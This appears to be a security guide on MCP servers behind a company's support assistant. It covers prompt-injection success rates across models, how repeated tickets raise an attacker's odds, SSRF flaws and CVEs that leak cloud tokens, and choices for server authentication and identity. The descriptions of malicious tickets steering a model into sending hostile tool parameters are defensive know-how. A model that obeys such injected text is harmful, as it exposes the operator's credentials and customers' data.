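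| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These rates are far lower than those in the MCP studies, and most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved a graphical screen, which the support assistant doesn't use. Gray Swan ran the test without the prompt injection safeguards that Anthropic adds to many of its products, so in that respect it was stricter than normal use. General safety filters stayed on and in some scenarios redirected the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the rates don't measure Fable 5.1 alone.

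The rates may understate the risk in practice because of how the attacks were chosen. Anthropic reports only on models that contestants had not attacked, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better against it. The 0.1% therefore measures how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks developed against other models, and an attacker who practises on Fable 5.1 itself may do better. The figure will also soon be out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9.

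Attack success rates for a single model can vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat compared figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. On a graphical screen, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Operators who want to use a published rate should therefore look for one from a setting like their own, which for the support assistant means a test in which the model reads outsiders' text and calls storage tools.

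Cross reports that on October 7, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13% for resisting indirect injection. If the scores are shares of test cases, the model failed 0.01% of the direct tests and 2.87% of the indirect ones, a failure rate almost 300 times as high. A company that tests its assistant only by typing hostile requests into the chat window would miss most of this weakness. The indirect-injection score doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different tests.

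Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have resisted the attacks in most published benchmarks. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes the company's own benchmark as the only known one in which attacks on that model succeeded. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and generates new attacks from ones that the company has found in real systems. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its claim is a useful warning that a perfect score may mean only that a benchmark doesn't contain the attack that works.

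### Why a low rate is not enough

An outsider who can open one ticket can usually open another. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that it fails is 0.99, and the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

At 1% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. At 0.1%, the rate in the test of Fable 5.1, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance and 1,000 give 63%. Making the model ten times as resistant is a real improvement, but the attacker can offset it by sending about ten times as many tickets, which takes little effort.

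The calculation makes three assumptions, none of which is quite true in practice: every attempt has the same chance of success, the attempts are independent, and the attacker can make all 100 before anybody notices and blocks them.

Attempts on the same system tend to fail for the same reasons, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than it would be if they were independent. In an extreme case, one company in 100 has an assistant that always follows injected instructions, and the other 99 have assistants that never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks a company at random and sends it 100 tickets still has only a 1% chance of success. Published measurements fall between this case and full independence. For Claude Opus 5, a rate of 0.4% per attempt would give 5.8% after 15 independent attempts, and Gray Swan measured 4.8%. The gap is much wider for Claude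 Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen, where a rate of 17.8% per attempt would give 86% after 10 independent attempts. According to VentureBeat, the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

An attacker who learns from failures can raise the total instead. Gray Swan's benchmark draws on a fixed collection of attacks, whereas a customer who receives a reply to each ticket can see what the assistant did and adjust the next ticket. The attempts also needn't come from one person or go to one company. If 1,000 companies used the same assistant and each received one malicious ticket, a success rate of 0.1% would mean an average of one successful attack.

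## Checking what the server does with the parameters it receives

Once a malicious ticket has misled the model, an outsider controls a parameter, and the harm depends on what the server's code does with that parameter. In the examples so far, the parameter named a file, a repository or a database table, and the server read something it should not have. The outcome can be worse if the parameter determines where the server sends a network request, because the outsider may then obtain the server's credential and use it directly, without misleading the model again.

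### How a forged request exposes a credential

This fault is server-side request forgery (SSRF). GCVE's *CWE-918*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a server fetching a web address received from another component without making sure the request goes to the expected destination. The catalogue links 6,723 recorded vulnerabilities to the entry, so SSRF is common well beyond MCP.

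Many tools legitimately fetch web pages, including one in the Markdownify MCP server that converts a page into plain text. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that this tool originally checked only that the model had supplied an address. An outsider who steered the model could therefore make the server request pages on its own machine that nobody can reach from the internet.

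A server with this fault can expose cloud credentials in two ways. One is by attaching its access token to a request without checking the destination, so whoever runs the destination can copy the token. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the token only in transit.

The other way is through the metadata service, an internal service that gives programs hosted on a cloud platform credentials and details of their environment. It doesn't answer requests from the internet, but it does answer requests from an MCP server running in the cloud. The server fetches the credentials as it would any web page and returns them as a tool result. An outsider who can call the server directly can read that result, while one who can only write tickets still has to get it out of the assistant, perhaps through a draft reply.

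Direct calls are a realistic possibility. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked authentication through OAuth, the standard on which MCP bases its authorisation rules. Some of these may have used another kind of login. The study's 68 reportable vulnerabilities included SSRF aimed at metadata services. Attackers already exploit this kind of flaw outside MCP. In *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow*, Ahmed (2026) reported attacks on MLflow, a platform for machine learning projects, through an SSRF vulnerability that can expose cloud metadata to people without a login.

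### CVE-2026-26118 in Microsoft's server

Microsoft's own MCP server had a flaw that could send its token to the wrong host. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory published on March 10, 2026, records it as CVE-2026-26118. (A CVE number identifies one publicly recorded vulnerability.)

The flaw affected tools that expect an Azure resource identifier, text that names a resource such as a storage account. An attacker who could interact with the agent could submit a web address instead of the identifier. The server then sent a request to that address. According to the advisory, the server "may include its managed identity token" in that request. The attacker could capture the token without administrative access.

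A captured token gives the attacker only the permissions of the server's managed identity. In the invented company, those are the read roles on 6 storage accounts, and no check in the assistant or the MCP server would limit how the attacker used them.

Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale. The score reflects an attack that works over the network, has low complexity, needs only low privileges and requires no user action. It also reflects a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact on integrity and availability would be lower for a server whose identity can only read, so the score somewhat overstates the harm to the invented company.

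The advisory describes an attacker who interacts with the agent. It doesn't mention indirect prompt injection, but a ticket might be enough for the attack, because the model could copy an address from the ticket into the parameter.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.0.2 and, for the 2.0 line, in version 2.0.0-beta.17. The invented company would have the fix if it had started with the stable 2.0 release of April 10. Companies with older copies have to install the update themselves. They can't rely on switching off a few services instead, because the advisory doesn't list the affected tools or explain when the server sends the token. On March 20, Microsoft added a list of the server's package formats (NuGet, npm and PyPI), and a company looking for old copies needs to search for all of them.

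At publication, Microsoft knew of no exploitation and no earlier public disclosure, and it considered exploitation "less likely". The advisory credits Daniel Santos of Microsoft with the finding. Many web pages confuse his finding with a separate one by the security company Token Security.

### Three flaws in Google's MCP Toolbox

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source MCP server, had a very similar flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-16481 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a tool that fetches healthcare records page by page. The tool accepted the address of the next page as a parameter, and the server attached its token to every outgoing request, whatever the host. Google rated the flaw 8.4. It affected versions 0.19.1 to 1.4.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026).

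The address could come directly from an attacker or from the data, since the link to the next page arrives with the records. The server leaked either its service account's token or the user's, depending on the configuration. Letting a server act with the user's rights therefore doesn't fix this flaw, although it changes whose access the attacker gains.

Three days after that record appeared, the same database published one for another flaw in the Toolbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and lists a severity of 8.0. The flaw was in a general tool for calling web services, where the caller supplies part of the path, the portion of a web address after the hostname. The Toolbox partly cleaned this input, but its HTTP client freely followed redirects, which are web server responses that send the client to another address. The client also didn't check the numeric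 internet address (IP address) of its target. A caller could therefore supply a path that led the server to an internal system or to any host on the internet.

Google's description attributes the path to "an attacker or a malicious data-driven prompt". The vendor itself therefore recognises that text in a model's data can trigger an ordinary server flaw. The description mentions unauthorised requests but no leaked token, so the flaw's consequences depend on what the server can reach. The full record, Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), credits Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, with finding the flaw. In a July 31 note in the record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none".

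The same tool had needed a correction a month earlier. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53652 · Google · Mcp Toolbox For Databases* (2026) describes a flaw with a severity of 9.3. The server checked that a path parameter didn't change the host, but it resolved segments that mean "one level up" only after the check. A request could therefore go to the right host but reach parts of the service outside the one the operator had configured. Checking the host is not enough when a parameter also supplies the path.

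### Is the fault structural?

In May 2026 Mohiuddin argued that SSRF in MCP servers was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), by October five organisations had fixed flaws he had reported: Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin wrote that his argument was no longer a guess.

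The most instructive case is JPMorgan's server for searching documentation, which had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's address. This account comes from Mohiuddin, who rates the finding medium severity and reports that the bank confirmed and fixed it.

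The case weakens the claim in one respect, because it shows that programmers can use MCP without making this mistake. Amazon's programmers avoided it, and JPMorgan's avoided it in one of two tools. But the case also shows how easily a team that knows about the danger can miss one tool.

The prediction is a weak test because it would probably have come true for any technology that fetches web addresses. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* describes an MCP server as a web API (an interface through which programs call each other) with the same vulnerabilities as any other. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reports two flaws in Laravel, a framework for building websites. The SSRF flaw was in Laravel's AI kit, not its MCP package, and arose because two adapters for chat interfaces fetched files from unchecked addresses. The flaw in the MCP package concerned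 a login redirect.

Mohiuddin's five successes also don't show how common the fault is, since that depends on how many servers he examined. Broader surveys give conflicting figures. *MCP-38* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that up to 30% of tested MCP servers are open to SSRF, and Elusive Thoughts (2026), a personal blog, gives 36.7%. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 14,353 servers, found security problems of any kind in only 15.2%, and the most common was network exposure without authentication. The samples and methods differ, and an automated scan can miss SSRF, so the census doesn't refute the higher estimates. It is still the better evidence because its size is known and it reports its precision.

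The share of all servers with the flaw is an awkward measure, because a server that never handles addresses can hardly have it. Shi and colleagues classified 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that 14.8% were mainly for web access. A proper test of Mohiuddin's claim would compare such tools with similar functions in ordinary web software, which none of these studies did.

MCP does contribute to the problem, however. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Smith in Action* that it standardises how applications call tools but leaves input validation to each server. The parameters are then filled in by a model that reads outsiders' text, often without any programmer having decided which values are reasonable. The problem can fairly be called structural, because the protocol leaves thousands of separate teams to write their own checks. Among 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues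 collected from 45 MCP servers, 81% involved untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation without adequate checks. That figure is a share of the vulnerabilities collected, so it doesn't show that most MCP servers have the flaw.

### What the protocol requires

The MCP specification's chapter on tools requires servers to "validate all tool inputs". *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, therefore goes too far in stating that the specification contains no binding security requirements.

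That requirement is very general, though. The Model Context Protocol chapter doesn't explain what a server should validate an address against, and it mentions neither SSRF nor redirects. A programmer might check only that a parameter is a text string, as the schema requires, and believe that this is enough.

The protocol's detailed advice on SSRF is in its separate security guidance, which is mainly for clients and does not cover tool parameters. When a client connects to a server that requires a login, it fetches metadata that includes the addresses where it can log in. A malicious server can put internal addresses in that metadata. The protocol therefore requires clients that run on a server to consider SSRF when they fetch login-related addresses, and it extends the advice to the servers that issue tokens.

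GitLab's advisory database records one such client-side flaw in ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers. ToolHive had functions that rejected internal addresses, but the code that fetched login metadata never called them.

Most of the advice for clients applies equally to a tool that fetches URLs. Syed's draft explicitly extends it to servers, which would have to check the IP address when they connect and again for every redirect they follow. The draft is not binding and was due to expire on December 3, 2026, so an operator who wants these rules has to add them to the company's own review.

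### Why address checks fail

A reviewer who finds an address check in the code can't assume it works. Several MCP servers needed a second fix because the first had checked the wrong thing.

The simplest mistake is to check only the text of the hostname. SearXNG MCP Server, which lets models search the web, compared hostnames with a list of forbidden ones but never looked up the addresses they pointed to, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026). A domain's owner could therefore get past the check by pointing a harmless-looking name at an internal address. Similarly, the developers of a server for CKAN, a system for publishing open data, first filtered out IP addresses, but OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* records that some alternative names for the server's own machine still got through until version 0.4.106.

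GitLab's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) explains that MCP Atlassian, which connects models to workplace software, looked up a hostname's IP address and checked it once, but then looked the name up again when it connected. The owner of a domain can return a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second, a trick called DNS rebinding. An outsider without a login could use this to reach the metadata service. The hostname came from a header, a field sent along with the request, so a review limited to tool parameters would have missed the flaw.

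Redirects can cause the same problem after the server has checked the original address. GCVE lists a flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for AI agents, whose page-reading tool rejected internal addresses in the original request but then followed a redirect to one.

Even the right kind of check can contain errors. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65513* (2025) reported in December that attackers could bypass the test for private addresses in mcp-fetch-server, a widely copied type of server that fetches web pages. A year later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) recorded another SSRF flaw in the same package, with a severity of 9.2. This flaw was in the two functions that validate addresses, and version 1.2.0 fixed it. OffSeq knew of no exploitation when it published the record on December 2, 2026.

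The protocol's security guidance advises against writing IP address checks by hand, because addresses can take unusual forms that custom code often parses incorrectly. A maintained library is safer, but the best protection is a server that doesn't accept arbitrary addresses as parameters.

### Reviewing the parameters

In a small server, a reviewer can trace each tool parameter by hand through the code to where the server uses it. This should produce a short list of places where a parameter affects the destination of a request. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) automates the tracing. It treats every parameter as untrusted, follows it to sensitive operations such as network requests, and raises an alert if it finds no suitable check along the way.

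Tools also need to be reviewed together. Zha and colleagues scanned 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools and found 27,123 suspected flaws, 31% of which involved a chain of several tools. In their example, one tool blocks dangerous commands but doesn't inspect the files it runs, and a neighbouring tool can write such files. They tested a sample of the suspected flaws by hand, including 20 chains, and confirmed 19 of the chains. None of those 19 attacks worked when they called only the last tool in the chain, so a reviewer who approved each tool separately could have missed all of them.

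For each parameter that affects where the server sends a request, the reviewer should ask whether it needs to be an address. The storage tools need only an account name, because the server can build the address from it. Azure storage account names consist of 3 to 24 lower-case letters and digits, so checking the format excludes any web address. This check would suit the kind of parameter involved in CVE-2026-26118.

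A correctly formatted name may still belong to an account outside the company, so the server should compare the name with an allowlist. For the invented company, this list contains the 6 accounts that the three teams need. The NSA recommends checking both a parameter's format and whether it is valid in the context where the server will use it. A separate list for each calling program would follow that advice. The support assistant's list would have only 1 entry, so the server could ignore the model's value and insert that account name instead, which would also handle calls that leave the name out.

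The company runs Microsoft's code and may not want to maintain a modified copy, so it could put the check in a proxy, a program that passes messages between the client and the server. The July 2026 specification lets a server mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, where a proxy can read it easily. Relying on the header is safe only if the server rejects calls in which the header differs from the actual parameter. Otherwise, the proxy might approve one account while the server opens another.

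Some tools need to accept arbitrary URLs, for example to summarise any web page a user chooses. The server should then look up the host's IP address, reject it if it is internal, and otherwise connect to exactly that address. It should refuse redirects or check each one the same way.

The code that attaches a token should separately check that the request's final destination is one of the hosts the token is meant for. If it isn't, the code should send the request without the token or not send it at all. This check would have prevented the leak in Google's healthcare tool even though the address itself went unchecked. The code must repeat the check after a redirect.

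When the server rejects a call, the model normally receives the error message. If the server refuses an address, a detailed message could reveal the names of permitted accounts or internal hosts to the model, and through it to an outsider. It is safer for the server to return a plain refusal and record the details in a log that the model can't read.

Shi and colleagues propose an easier defence, which adds security warnings to the tool descriptions and has the model review its own calls before sending them. In their tests with 792 malicious prompts, the attack success rate was 0.13%, equivalent to one prompt. They note, with some justification, that code fixes are often incomplete. Markdownify's developers, for instance, restricted the permitted addresses after the SSRF report, but a user then pointed out that the filter could still be bypassed. However, a warning works only if the model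 follows it, and it does nothing against someone who calls the server without a model. The defence is a reasonable addition to the checks in the server, especially while operators wait for a fix, but a poor replacement for them.

### Limits outside the server's code

Because address checks fail so often, the operator also needs limits that hold when the code is wrong. They protect against different routes to a credential, so it is worth seeing which one each covers:

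| Control | If the server attaches its token to a request to an outside host | If the server queries the metadata service |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching tokens only for expected hosts | Keeps the token back | No effect, since the request needs no attached token |
| Blocking internal addresses | No effect | Blocks the request |
| Requiring a special header for metadata requests | No effect | Blocks it unless the outsider can also set headers |
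| Outbound filter that permits only expected hosts | Blocks the request | Blocks it if the filter also covers internal traffic |

A metadata service can require more than a simple request for an address. Elusive Thoughts recommends blocking IMDSv1, the older version of Amazon's service, which accepts such a request. The newer version requires the program to obtain a session token first and send it in a header, which an outsider who controls only an address usually can't arrange. Azure Container Apps, where the invented company runs its server, similarly requires a secret value in a header with each token request. The company gets this protection without any work of its own, but it wouldn't have stopped CVE-2026-26118, because there the server had obtained the token legitimately.

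An outbound filter restricts the connections a program can open, whatever its code tries to do. The NSA advises sending outside traffic through a filtering proxy that permits specific addresses and methods. The invented company's server needs to reach only the 6 storage accounts and the Azure services it uses for sign-in and logging. The filter should name those accounts individually. If it permitted Azure storage in general, a server with write access could still send data to an account that an attacker had rented from Microsoft. The filter's log is also useful, because any attempt to reach another destination would be suspicious.

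The server gets its own tokens from an internal address, so the operator can't block that address for the whole program. This matters most if one server both reads storage and fetches arbitrary web pages. The operator can instead sandbox the page-fetching tool, which means restricting what it can access, by running it as a separate program with no managed identity and no route to the internal network. An SSRF flaw in that tool would then expose no Azure credential.

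The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features, such as AppArmor or SELinux on Linux, and explicitly denying access to files and internal networks that the tool doesn't need. This takes effort to set up and can break a tool when an update changes what it requires. For the invented company, which offers only storage tools, a strict outbound filter provides most of the benefit with less setup and maintenance.

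If the company adopts all of this but keeps a single list of accounts for its three teams, a ticket could still lead the support assistant to request the payroll file from another team's account. The account name would be on the list, the request would go to an expected host, and the token would be sent only to Azure. To refuse the call, the server or Azure has to identify who the call is made for.

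## Choosing the identity the server acts with

The MCP server and then Azure must each allow a request for the payroll file. The server can identify the caller but has no separate list of accounts for each team. Azure has the account's rules but does not receive the caller's identity. An operator therefore has to decide both who may call the server and which identity the server uses in the cloud.

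The caller's identity and the identity the server uses in Azure are easy to confuse because they are the same when a developer runs the server on their own machine. The developer is normally the only person who calls the server, and it uses their personal Azure login. On a remote server, the two can differ. A company can have every employee log in to the server individually and still run it under one managed identity, in which case the requests Azure receives don't identify the employee they were made for.

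### What MCP's authorisation rules cover

In the protocol's first version, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (November 2024) left authentication (establishing who someone is) and authorisation (deciding what they may do) out of the core specification. Clients and servers could agree on their own methods.

In March 2025, Model Context Protocol added a framework based on OAuth 2.1. OAuth lets a program obtain a token from a login service, called an authorisation server, so that users don't have to give the program their passwords. Azure's authorisation server is Microsoft Entra ID. The June revision classed MCP servers as "resource servers", which accept tokens, and required clients to name the server a token is for (Model Context Protocol, 2025). After this change, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins (Parecki, 2025). Few teams that write storage tools are also experts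 in building a login service, so this removed a likely source of mistakes.

The November 2025 revision added "incremental scope consent", which lets a client start with few permissions and request more when a tool needs them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The few authorisation changes in the July 28, 2026 revision concern logins and client registration (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). If a login response names the authorisation server that sent it, clients must check the name, and they must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another. The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, in which an unknown client registers itself automatically.

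All these rules concern the connection between the client and the MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) covers requests from clients to restricted servers, and it makes authorisation optional. It excludes local servers that use standard input and output, which should take their credentials from their environment. A server can therefore follow every rule and still use an identity that can read the whole subscription.

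The newest rules also help only if the client supports them. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (January 2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 one, so an operator should check which version the company's client supports.

### Tokens that work at one server

Entra Diff's *Secure a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a copy of a Microsoft guide, explains how a client obtains a token. If the support assistant calls the server without one, the server rejects the call and directs it to Entra. The client then requests a token and gives the MCP server's web address as the destination. Entra issues the token only if this address exactly matches the one the company registered, so even a difference of a trailing slash makes the request fail.

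The resulting token's audience is the MCP server. Before running a tool, the server has to check the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and then whether its permissions cover the operation. A token for a signed-in user lists scopes, such as permission to read but not to execute. A token for a program acting on its own lists app roles, such as Mcp.Tools.ReadWrite.All in Microsoft's template. Microsoft advises against writing these checks by hand because a small error can silently admit unauthorised callers.

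Azure Storage won't accept this token, because its audience is the MCP server. The MCP specification forbids token passthrough, in which the client fetches a storage token and the server forwards it. A server that forwards tokens meant for another service can't reliably tell its callers apart, and a thief with a stolen token could use the server as a relay. According to MCP's security guidance, the cloud service's logs may also show a source and identity other than the MCP server that sent the request, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

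The server should instead obtain a second token for the cloud service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* calls it "a separate token, issued by the upstream authorization server". This rule does not specify whether the second token represents the server or the user.

Microsoft's *Set up authentication for Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools* describes an option called "OAuth identity passthrough" in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Each user signs in, and the agent calls the MCP server with that user's credentials. The name is confusingly similar to "token passthrough", but the option concerns how the agent logs in to the server and doesn't permit the server to forward the token it receives.

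### Why a state handle is not a login

Earlier revisions of the protocol let a remote server recognise a continuing conversation by its session ID. If the server used authorisation, Model Context Protocol (2025) still required a token with every HTTP request, even within a session. The July 2026 revision removed protocol sessions. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a state handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool parameter.

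Suppose the invented company added a tool that gathers a customer's documents and returns a handle for the collection. The model would write that handle into its next call, just as it writes a file name. The handle would also be in the model's context and could end up in a transcript or a draft reply. If the server accepted the handle as proof of identity, anyone who could call the server and had learned or guessed the handle could open the collection.

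The specification therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. Its security guidance recommends handles that are hard to guess, and suggests storing the data under both the handle and the user's ID. The server must take that ID from the verified token, because if the ID were another parameter, the model could fill it in and untrusted text could influence it.

This protects callers from each other only if each caller's token identifies them individually. If the support assistant logs in as itself, all its calls come from the same caller, whichever employee or ticket prompted them. One customer's ticket could then contain a handle from another customer's case, and the server would accept it. Individual logins would separate the employees, but not two tickets that the same employee handles. To separate tickets, the host would have to record which ticket each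 handle belongs to and enforce the match outside the model.

### How many servers admit anyone

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, give the best available estimate of how often operators omit the login. They found candidates through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed 7,973 live servers by opening an MCP connection to each. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any login, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. When the researchers checked 100 servers by hand, only one wasn't really an MCP server.

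In *Exposed by Design*, 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth, including those that use fixed keys. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. Differences in the samples probably explain some of the gap, since *Exposed by Design* drew candidates from software registries and developer platforms as well as internet scans.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its operator had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

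In July 2025, Trend Micro's *MCP Security* reported 492 servers with neither a login nor encryption, about 74% of them on major cloud platforms. By April 2026, Trend Micro's count had reached 1,467, according to *May 2026* (Saleme, 2026). Trend Micro, which sells security products, doesn't give the total number of servers alongside its counts, so the increase may simply reflect the growth of MCP. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a review of 7,000 servers by another vendor, Backslash Security, which found hundreds open to anyone on the same local network. An internal address is therefore a poor substitute for a login, particularly where visitors share the office network.

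Using OAuth isn't enough either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The researchers selected only servers that supported this kind of registration and that they were able to test, 119 of the 2,428 that used OAuth, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed. It is still a good reason to avoid dynamic registration. The invented company has only a few calling programs and can register them by hand.

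### One identity for every caller

An early version of Microsoft's Azure MCP Server required no login. Token Security's *MCPwned* (March 2026) describes how anyone who could reach a remote copy over the network could use its tools. Every caller acted in Azure with the server's own identity, and so had the same rights. An identity shared by developers, administrators and other staff tends to collect the rights each group needs, so the least privileged caller gets access intended for the most privileged.

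Token Security also found a flaw that could let an intruder take over the server and steal its credentials. This flaw is separate from CVE-2026-26118, which could cause the server to send its token to an outside address. Microsoft removed the affected tool and the older type of remote connection. A few weeks later, it released a version with a new type of remote connection that requires a login and supports the on-behalf-of flow.

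The updated server acts with the calling user's permissions only if the operator chooses the on-behalf-of flow. Microsoft still offers a managed identity as the alternative. An operator who selects it gets the login, but all callers still share one set of rights in Azure. Token Security, an identity security vendor, concludes that the server now acts with the user's permissions, which is true only for the on-behalf-of flow.

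### Four ways to act in the cloud

The operator can give the server a stored key, one managed identity for all callers, a separate identity for each server or team, or the right to act for its users.

| Option | How the server gets access | Whose rights apply | Who appears in Azure's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored key | Someone places the key in its configuration, and the server presents it or exchanges it for a token | Those attached to the key | The key or the account behind it, but not the caller |
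| One shared managed identity | It requests a token from Azure's internal address | The shared identity's, for every caller | The shared identity |
| Separate managed identities | Each copy of the server requests its own token in the same way | Those of one team's identity | That team's identity |
| On-behalf-of flow | It exchanges the user's token for a new one at Entra | The signed-in user's | The user, and the application acting for that user |

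### Stored keys

A stored key works almost anywhere, including with services that support neither managed identities nor OAuth, and a developer can set it up in minutes. It is convenient because it is ordinary text, but that also makes it vulnerable. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most MCP servers received their credentials through command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file on the user's machine. Several official servers worked this way, including those for Google Maps and GitLab.

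Someone who copies such a key can use it from anywhere until somebody replaces it, which may take years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found more than 64% still valid in January 2026. It also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian, which sells tools that detect leaked secrets, searched only published files, so these counts don't show what share of MCP servers leak their keys.

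*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined how servers expect to receive credentials. The study used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, which explain how to install and use the software. According to these files, 88% of the servers need credentials. About 53% use fixed keys or access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. For another 26.4%, the model couldn't identify the type.

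Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells credential management for AI agents, but Skverer acknowledges the method's limits and warns that the 88% is probably inaccurate. The sample may also be smaller than it looks, since about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server. A more serious problem for someone choosing an Azure identity is that the survey had no category for managed identities. Its categories were API keys, access tokens, OAuth and unknown, so it can't show how many servers use managed identities.

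For servers hosted in Azure, Microsoft's *MCP01* recommends managed identities by default and stored keys only where nothing else works, such as with an outside company's service. Those keys belong in Azure Key Vault, a protected store from which the server fetches them at runtime. This keeps them out of the source code, but the server still holds a usable key after fetching it. The guide also warns that secrets passed during tool calls can remain in a model's context, where a later prompt might extract them.

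The invented company has no reason to use a stored key, because Azure Storage accepts managed identities. A storage account's access key would be a particularly bad choice, since it gives full access to the account's data. A server with that key could write and delete files even if its managed identity had read-only roles.

### Shared and separate managed identities

A managed identity removes the stored secret and needs no signed-in user. With a single identity for all three teams, the company has one set of role assignments to maintain and one name to look for in Azure's logs. But every call then carries the combined rights that the three teams need. The log may show that the server read the payroll file, but not whether payroll staff or the support assistant requested it.

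A list of permitted accounts for each caller would stop a misled support assistant from opening the payroll file. But only the server's code would enforce the list, so Azure would still allow the request if that check failed. An intruder who stole the server's token would also bypass the check.

With separate identities, Azure enforces the restriction. The company could run three copies of the server, each with its own managed identity and only the roles its team needs. If a ticket then led the support assistant to name the payroll account in a request, Azure would refuse it whatever the server's code did. The login rules also have to limit each assistant to its own team's copy, because separate identities achieve little if the support assistant can call the payroll team's copy.

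Running one copy with three identities costs less but is less secure. The server would choose an identity after checking who was calling, so a mistake could give one team another team's rights. An intruder who took control of the server could also request tokens for all three identities.

Separate copies add software to update and role assignments to review. They also don't distinguish between people on the same team, because everyone who uses the support assistant has the same access through it. This hardly matters for the support team, since all its members need the same account.

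According to Microsoft, all unpublished agents in a Foundry project share one identity, and an agent gets its own only when somebody publishes it. Tests before publication can therefore succeed with permissions that the published agent lacks, or hide the fact that two agents were sharing access. The agent's identity also covers only its side of the connection. If the MCP server has its own managed identity, Azure checks that identity's roles when the server opens a file.

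### Acting for the signed-in user

In the on-behalf-of flow, a support employee signs in through Entra, and the assistant receives a token in the employee's name with the MCP server as its audience. The assistant sends this token with the tool call, and the server checks it. The server then sends the token and its own credential to Entra and requests a token for Azure Storage. If the company has allowed the server to act for its users, Entra issues a new token, also in the employee's name but with storage as the audience. Azure then checks the employee's role assignments. The flow complies with the ban on token passthrough because the server never sends the original token to storage.

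This lets Azure identify which employee is requesting the payroll file and refuse anyone without payroll rights, even if the server's own checks fail. Azure also logs the employee's identity, though that doesn't prove the employee intended the request.

The flow suits services where users already have different rights. This is common among public MCP servers. Of the 119 that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected to other services through delegated authorisation. The flow fits the support team less well, because its employees currently need no access to Azure Storage; the server reads the files for them. Under the on-behalf-of flow, each employee would need a reading role on the storage account, probably through a group, and could then open the files with other programs, outside any controls in the assistant.

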